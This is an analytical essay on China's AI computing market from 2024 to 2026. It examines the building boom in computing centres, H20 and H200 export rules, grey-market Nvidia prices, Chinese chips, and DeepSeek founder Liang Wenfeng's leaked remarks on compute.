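Lianhua is the best known of the newcomers because its main product is the seasoning monosodium glutamate. Lianhua (莲花控股, 2024) described computing as a "second growth curve" that it began to pursue in 2023, and named a chemicals company among the others that entered the business that year. Its net profit in 2023 was 131 million yuan, so one cluster like Qiu's would have cost it more than two and a half years' profit. It publishes detailed progress reports because the local securities regulator sent it a warning letter in November 2023 and ordered it to explain its computing business publicly.

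Lianhua later did better than Qiu's account would suggest. Customers were using 97% of its 540 GPU servers at the end of May 2026, according to a company disclosure in the China Securities Journal (中国证券报, 2026). But Lianhua's 2026 report under the same title still lists the 64 expensive servers it ordered in August 2024 as undelivered. Their price of 2.55 million yuan is therefore what a seller agreed to, and there is no sign that Lianhua ever paid it in full.

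Changes in local governments' contracts reflect the role of subsidies. A software executive told TMTPost that officials used to be satisfied if a centre was built, but now wanted someone who could run it. ChinaTalk gives the example of Dezhou, a city in Shandong, whose tender for a project of about 200 million yuan required the contractor to operate it for at least five years and meet a minimum annual income from computing.

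The wait for newer chips is a weaker explanation. The October article names Nvidia's GB200, which offers cheaper computing than the H100, but Nvidia could not legally sell it to China. Chinese customers would have had less reason than Western ones to wait for it, unless they planned to rent it abroad or buy it on the grey market.

Qiu's October article also greatly exaggerates the building boom, giving a figure of about 13,000 intelligent computing centres built in two years, which KrASIA repeated. In December Qiu used 13,000 for projects that apply computing power, such as AI systems for factories or hospitals, which is much more plausible. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, counted 60 completed intelligent computing centres by the end of 2023 in its *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025). Caijing found at least 30 more projects out to tender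 between January and mid-October 2024. Even if Caijing missed most of the projects, the total would be in the hundreds.

### Two of the "Six Tigers" stop training

Demand for training fell while all this capacity was arriving. That autumn Zhou Xinyu reported for 36Kr that at least two of China's "Six Tigers" were giving up pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The six are the start-ups Zhipu, 01.AI, MiniMax, Baichuan, Moonshot and Stepfun. Zhou didn't name the two. According to the English version, KrASIA's *Two of China's AI tigers abandon pre-trained models to pursue app-driven growth*, both had cut their pre-training teams and moved staff to applications, and one was gradually replacing its own model with OpenAI's in its main product.

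Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, denied the story on 16 October. "We officially refute this," he said, adding that his company would never abandon pre-training, as TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024) reported. He was launching a new model that 01.AI had trained itself, which gave him some evidence for the denial but also a strong reason to make it, and he could speak for only one of the six companies. In January 2025, Lee said that 01.AI would stop training very large models, and much of its training team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba.

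Zhou's sources mostly blamed a lack of money. Price cuts had not brought in profitable customers, free models such as Llama 3.1 had lowered what clients would pay, and investors were pessimistic about the next funding round. In the spring, Xia had said that model companies had money but lacked chips. The export rules made the money run out faster. The article cites Elon Musk's estimate that training GPT-5 could take 30,000 to 50,000 H100s. At Qiu's price for a finished cluster, even 30,000 would cost more than 10 billion yuan, or two of the Tigers' average recent funding rounds.

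### A glut and a shortage at once

China had hundreds of thousands of idle chips in 2024, while Liang Wenfeng was complaining that he couldn't get enough. Both can be true because training a large model requires many chips in one place, and Xia had put the minimum for a GPT-4-level model at 10,000 chips.

Suppose a company rents ten clusters of 1,024 A100s in ten cities to train a model with 70 billion parameters, and each training step covers 4 million tokens. One cluster needs about 13 seconds of arithmetic per step. Ten clusters sharing the work need 1.3 seconds, but they must then pool their corrections to the model. At two bytes per parameter, one set of corrections is 140 gigabytes, which takes 11 seconds to send over a line that carries 100 gigabits a second. The step therefore takes more than 12 seconds, so the company has paid for ten clusters but trains at about the speed of one.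 Engineers can exchange corrections less often or compress them, but this makes training harder to get right. They can install far faster connections inside a single data centre.

An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, divided China's 10,000-chip clusters into three kinds, as ChinaTalk recounts. "Fake" clusters are spread over several sites, with a few hundred or a few thousand chips at each. "Pseudo" clusters are in one building, but their owners split the chips up to train separate models. Only "true" clusters can use all 10,000 chips on a single model. Alibaba sells cloud computing and was lobbying the government to favour it over small private centres, so An had a reason to disparage competitors. The distinction is still sound, and it also applies to smaller clusters. In July 2026, with H100 servers on offer at 80,000 yuan, a provider still said that no single supplier could deliver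 128 of them as one cluster, according to SMM's *Two buyers each seek 128 H100 units; suppliers question authenticity* (2026).

Inference doesn't have this problem. A model with 70 billion parameters fits on one eight-card server, so a small centre in a remote province can answer users' requests if its owner can run it reliably. Many owners couldn't. A technical expert told TMTPost that speculators had put chips into whatever data centre they could find without solving basic problems of stability. There also weren't yet enough requests to fill the capacity that companies had bought for training, even though Baidu's models went from processing 250 billion tokens a day in May 2024 to 1 trillion in August. Cloud and telecom companies told Caijing that China had enough computing power for the short term but not for the long term, and some technical experts expected the lull to end by the middle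 of 2025.

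## 2025 and 2026: the H20 ban, Chinese chips and renewed scarcity

Demand recovered earlier than those experts expected. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Tencent began adding DeepSeek's models to its WeChat app in February, and China's internet companies suddenly needed much more compute for inference. The best chip Nvidia could legally sell them was the H20. The US government blocked its sale to China in April and allowed it again in July.

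### How many H20s did they stockpile?

Intelligent Emergence covered the H20's return in July 2025 and put the stockpile at "more than 100,000" chips. Nikkei Asia gave a much higher figure in a story that KrASIA republished, reporting that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked Nvidia for about one million H20s, by the end of May if possible.

That million is the number of chips requested, and Nikkei's source said Nvidia delivered fewer. Another source valued the orders at more than $12 billion and said several billion dollars' worth had shipped before the ban. If "several billion" means three to five billion, that would be between 250,000 and 420,000 H20s at $12,000 each. A stockpile of a million is therefore too high, and 100,000 looks too low for the three companies together, though it could be right for one of them. The 100,000 figure could also be a million with a zero dropped, since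 the two numbers are written 10万 and 100万 in Chinese.

The July article also puts the H20's computing power at 15% of the H100's, which is correct for arithmetic speed. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so the figure also agrees with MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, which calls the H200 "more than six times more powerful" than the H20.

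For inference, the H20's speed relative to the H100 depends on how many users each chip serves at once. To generate the next token for every user, a chip reads each parameter from memory once and does about two operations with it per user. At two bytes per parameter, the H20 can read 2 trillion parameters a second and can do the arithmetic at that rate for up to 37 users. The H100 reads only 1.7 trillion a second but can do the arithmetic for about 295 users. So the H20 is roughly 19% faster with a few dozen users but falls to 15% of the H100's speed with several hundred. Nikkei's figure of 20% is about right for a busy service but far too low for a quiet one.

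### The turn to Chinese chips

Intelligent Emergence reported that customers booked all of Chinese chipmakers' capacity during the three-month ban. Customers had few alternatives and Chinese factories could make only a limited number of chips, so the bookings show how badly customers needed chips, not whether they liked the Chinese ones.

The article's other sign of a boom was the revenue of Cambricon, a Shanghai-listed chipmaker. Cambricon did not publish its half-year results until late August (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia's China-based rival posts 4,300% revenue jump*), so the article, written in July, probably relied on results up to March. In that case, the surge began before the ban. Cambricon was still small. Its 2025 revenue was 6.5 billion yuan, up 453%, according to Caixin Global's *Nvidia Gets License to Sell Advanced H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is about $0.9 billion, less than a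 tenth of the value of the rush orders for H20s.

Insiders disagreed in July 2025 on whether buyers would go back to Nvidia. Beijing began discouraging H20 purchases within weeks, so their predictions were never tested. Later evidence suggests that many buyers would have gone back. Caixin Global reported in March 2026 that the big cloud companies still preferred Nvidia, and that Chinese chips mostly matched the H20 but not the H200.

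On 21 August 2025 The Information reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on the H20. Cambricon's shares rose nearly 20% the next day, taking its market value past 500 billion yuan, about 77 times its full-year 2025 revenue. Ding Mao covered the aftermath for 36Kr, and KrASIA published an adapted English version, *Nvidia's H20 pause sparks rally in China's GPU stocks*.

Ding offers three explanations for the halt: Nvidia was moving production to newer chips, Washington's 15% share of sales had made the H20 worse value, and Chinese competitors were improving. For the second, Ding cites an analyst's forecast that H20 prices could rise by about 18%. That is roughly the increase needed to pass the full cost on to buyers, because Nvidia would have to charge 17.6% more to keep the same amount after giving up 15%.

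The list omits official pressure on Chinese buyers. Ding describes the internet regulator's questions about backdoors and says that security concerns may have put buyers off. But Chinese officials were discouraging purchases that month, which is at least as good an explanation as the other three. One would expect a Beijing publisher to leave this out, although something may have been cut in the English adaptation.

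DeepSeek also helped the rally when it released V3.1 on 21 August. The model uses a number format called UE8M0 FP8 that suits the next generation of Chinese chips, and investors treated this as a win for Chinese hardware. FP8 stores each number in eight bits instead of sixteen, which nearly doubles a chip's speed, according to analysts at CITIC Securities. Blocks of these numbers share a scaling factor, and UE8M0 restricts that factor to powers of two, so the chip can apply it by changing an exponent instead of multiplying. Nvidia's Blackwell chips support the same kind of scaling, so the format helps Chinese chips catch up but doesn't give them an advantage.

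### Chips outside the mainland

Besides stockpiling and buying Chinese chips, Chinese companies were looking into buying Nvidia chips outside China, setting up subsidiaries or affiliates abroad, and working with partners such as telecom operators, according to Nikkei's sources. Some already had data centres abroad where they could put the chips. Alibaba ran data centres in 13 countries in addition to its sites in mainland China and Hong Kong, and ByteDance had them in Southeast Asia and Europe, including Ireland and Norway.

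Nvidia's accounts are a poor guide to how much of this went on, because they report revenue by billing address. Singapore made up 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, but Nikkei notes that goods shipped there made up less than 2% of the total. Singapore's share was still about a fifth a year later, according to Asia Times. Asia Times also reports that the US House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export control.

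36Kr's reporting on the H200 is hard to find. ETO's *U.S. takes a cut of H200 sales* (2026) credits "36kr" with one item, from 9 December 2025, on President Trump's decision to allow sales for a 25% share of the revenue. Other outlets are much more useful for what happened next. Liu's *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* reported that Beijing would approve a small number of purchases to offset a shortage. Beijing wanted companies to keep most of these chips outside the mainland, and The Standard reports that regulators told them they could use the chips in Hong Kong.

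The distance barely slows training, because the chips all sit in one building and only the data and the finished model cross the border. Two trillion tokens of text take up roughly 8 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line can move in about eleven minutes.

Electricity is a bigger problem. Hong Kong has about 581 megawatts of data-centre capacity, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules*. A server with eight H200s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August need around 25 megawatts before cooling. A single company's full allowance of 100,000 chips would need 125 megawatts. Business Standard (2026) puts Nvidia's stock of H200s, mostly made for China, at about 500,000, which would need more power than all of Hong Kong's data centres have.

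The Asia Business Daily's *China Allows Import of Nvidia H200 Chips to Mainland* quoted one source as saying, "Everyone needs these chips," but ways to use them in Hong Kong were hard to find. Nvidia was also becoming more cautious. The Next Web reported that in July it removed more than half of its Asian customers from an internal list of approved buyers.

### Booked to 2028, or barely used

In 2026, 36Kr reported that customers had booked the leading suppliers' capacity as far ahead as 2028, while one computing park was using about 30% of its capacity and less than 20% of its mixed Chinese chips.

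A mix of chips from different makers is hard to use because each maker has its own software. Most AI programs are written for Nvidia's CUDA, and Huawei's equivalent is CANN. To move a model to a new chip, engineers have to adapt or rewrite the small programs that do the model's arithmetic, then check that the results and speed are still acceptable. They have to repeat some of this work for every new model, and local computing parks seldom have the staff to do it.

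Training across several makes is harder still. The software that pools corrections between chips usually works only within one make. Even if engineers get around that, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones. If half the chips in a cluster each run at 300 trillion operations a second and the other half at 150 trillion, and all get an equal share of the work, the fast chips spend half their time waiting and the cluster loses a third of its capacity. Engineers can give the fast chips more work, but they have to find a new balance for each model. In practice, a park with 250 chips from each of four makers has four small clusters, which are of little use to a customer who wants a thousand chips.

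Nvidia chips were becoming much more expensive at the same time. The table shows prices that the Financial Times collected from chip traders, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. It also includes an H200 valuation that TrendForce took from a Chinese report. The prices are in yuan because Tom's Hardware's dollar conversions are inconsistent, with 600,000 yuan given as both $82,000 and $67,000.

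| Hardware | Earlier price (yuan) | Price in 2026 (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 server | About 200,000, late 2025 | Up to 600,000 |
| RTX 6000 Pro card | About 50,000, start of 2026 | Up to 130,000 |
| H200 system, used | 2.45 million new, February 2025 | 3 million |
| DGX B300 server | About half as much six months before | More than 8 million |

An A100 in an eight-chip server now costs up to 75,000 yuan. High-Flyer paid about 100,000 yuan per chip for a complete new cluster in 2021, so Liang Wenfeng's description of Nvidia cards as "hard currency" has held up well. Someone bought the H200 system ten months before Washington agreed to license the chip for China, so it probably came through the grey market.

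Tighter supply accounts for much of the rise. The United States stepped up enforcement at the end of 2025 and in March 2026 charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme. Taiwan and Malaysia opened their own investigations, and Chinese customs was blocking the legal H200s. Demand was also growing, with the number of tokens processed by Chinese AI services rising from 100 billion a day in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to official figures that TrendForce cites.

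TrendForce's source also blames more expensive components, especially memory. That can explain the higher price of new servers, but it can explain why existing servers tripled in value only insofar as buyers compare them with new ones. Rents have risen too. In 2024 computing was cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, but a Financial Times survey found that it now cost as much or more.

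The shortage was of chips that customers could readily use, so Chinese chips could sit idle while A100s went for three times the price. A buyer can run an old A100 with existing software, but a newer Chinese chip in a computing park that mixes different chips may need months of engineering first.

### Liang's meeting with investors

In July 2026 the text of a four-hour online meeting between Liang and DeepSeek's investors leaked. It contained his fullest remarks on compute since 2024. 36Kr reposted a version from Tencent Technology. Tencent owns that outlet and, according to Guiji Guancha Pro's list of investors, had just put 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek.

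Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site, hosts a longer transcript with a note that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. The transcript is probably genuine in substance. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reported that the news outlet Yicai had seen minutes with the same remarks. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round. Individual numbers are less reliable because many passages in the transcript are garbled.

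The meeting probably took place in May or June, because Liang mentions a late-April model release and expects the next one at the end of June.

He told investors that nearly every gap with the United States, in talent, models or applications, was due to a shortage of compute. Researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments and learn less. The largest American models, he said, use about 800 billion parameters for each token, compared with tens of billions in China. American companies don't publish this number, so the 800 billion figure is his guess. He estimated that training such a model would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, not counting the chips needed for research.

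Liang told investors that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. That would mean it had fewer than 10,000 before then. SemiAnalysis's breakdown from January 2025 comes to about 27,700 H100 equivalents, so one of the two figures is badly wrong, unless High-Flyer kept most of the chips for itself. Liang knows the real number, while SemiAnalysis had to estimate it. But he was explaining why he needed to spend investors' money on chips, and he was unlikely to volunteer that DeepSeek had owned thousands of banned H100s.

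Chips were so hard to get that Liang said his purchasing department would be doing superbly if it managed to spend 20 billion yuan in a year. At the black-market price of a B300 server, that sum would buy about 20,000 chips. The whole 50 billion yuan funding round would buy about 50,000, just enough for the training run he described, leaving nothing for the building, the electricity or the research. He was willing to pay above the normal price because DeepSeek sets its prices to earn back the cost of a server in ten months, while owners who only rent out their chips wait years.

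Most of the machines on order were Nvidia's. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, which Liang considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's current chips. He said the big internet companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could buy some "noncompliant" chips. Liang didn't say whose rules those chips broke or where DeepSeek would run them. But few licensed H200s had reached China by then, so large new deliveries of Nvidia hardware are hard to explain without the grey market or data centres abroad.

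### One-twentieth of the compute, but how far behind?

Liang said China was doing the same work as America with a twentieth of the compute, but later. Within a few sentences, he variously put the delay at 12 months, 12 to 18 months, 6 to 12 months, two years, and one to two years. He aimed to cut it to six or even three months. Elsewhere in the meeting, he said Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones that same year.

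The length of the delay matters because later developers need less compute for the same result. Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold a year. At that rate, a company two years behind needs only a ninth of what the leader used. To need only a twentieth, DeepSeek would have to be 2.2 times as efficient as a typical developer if it is two years behind, or more than eleven times as efficient if it is six months behind. Being 2.2 times as efficient would be good engineering, while eleven times would be extraordinary. Liang's estimates cover both delays.

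His view had changed since 2024, when he told Waves that Chinese companies might need four times the compute for the same result because of weaker methods and data. By 2026 he no longer treated know-how as a separate gap. He was also much more hopeful about Chinese chips. In 2024 he had stressed that their makers lacked a technical community like Nvidia's. Now he expected DeepSeek's own work with Huawei to show within a year that the chips' software was good enough, partly through TileLang, a programming language that makes it easier to move models between chips. He saw production capacity as the only remaining problem.

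Other Chinese developers also saw compute as their main constraint. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing summit in January 2026 that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Liang's factor of twenty falls within that range. Speakers at the summit put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at under 20%.

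Liang gave compute less weight in other parts of his remarks. He said sales to businesses would ultimately depend on demand, not on chips. He saw the next big step as continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning on the job as a new employee does. Exploratory research of this kind "needs very few" chips, he says in the translation by The Low Down, a newsletter. He also said that high-quality training data was limited by time. A stable team was the only thing he said DeepSeek could not do without.
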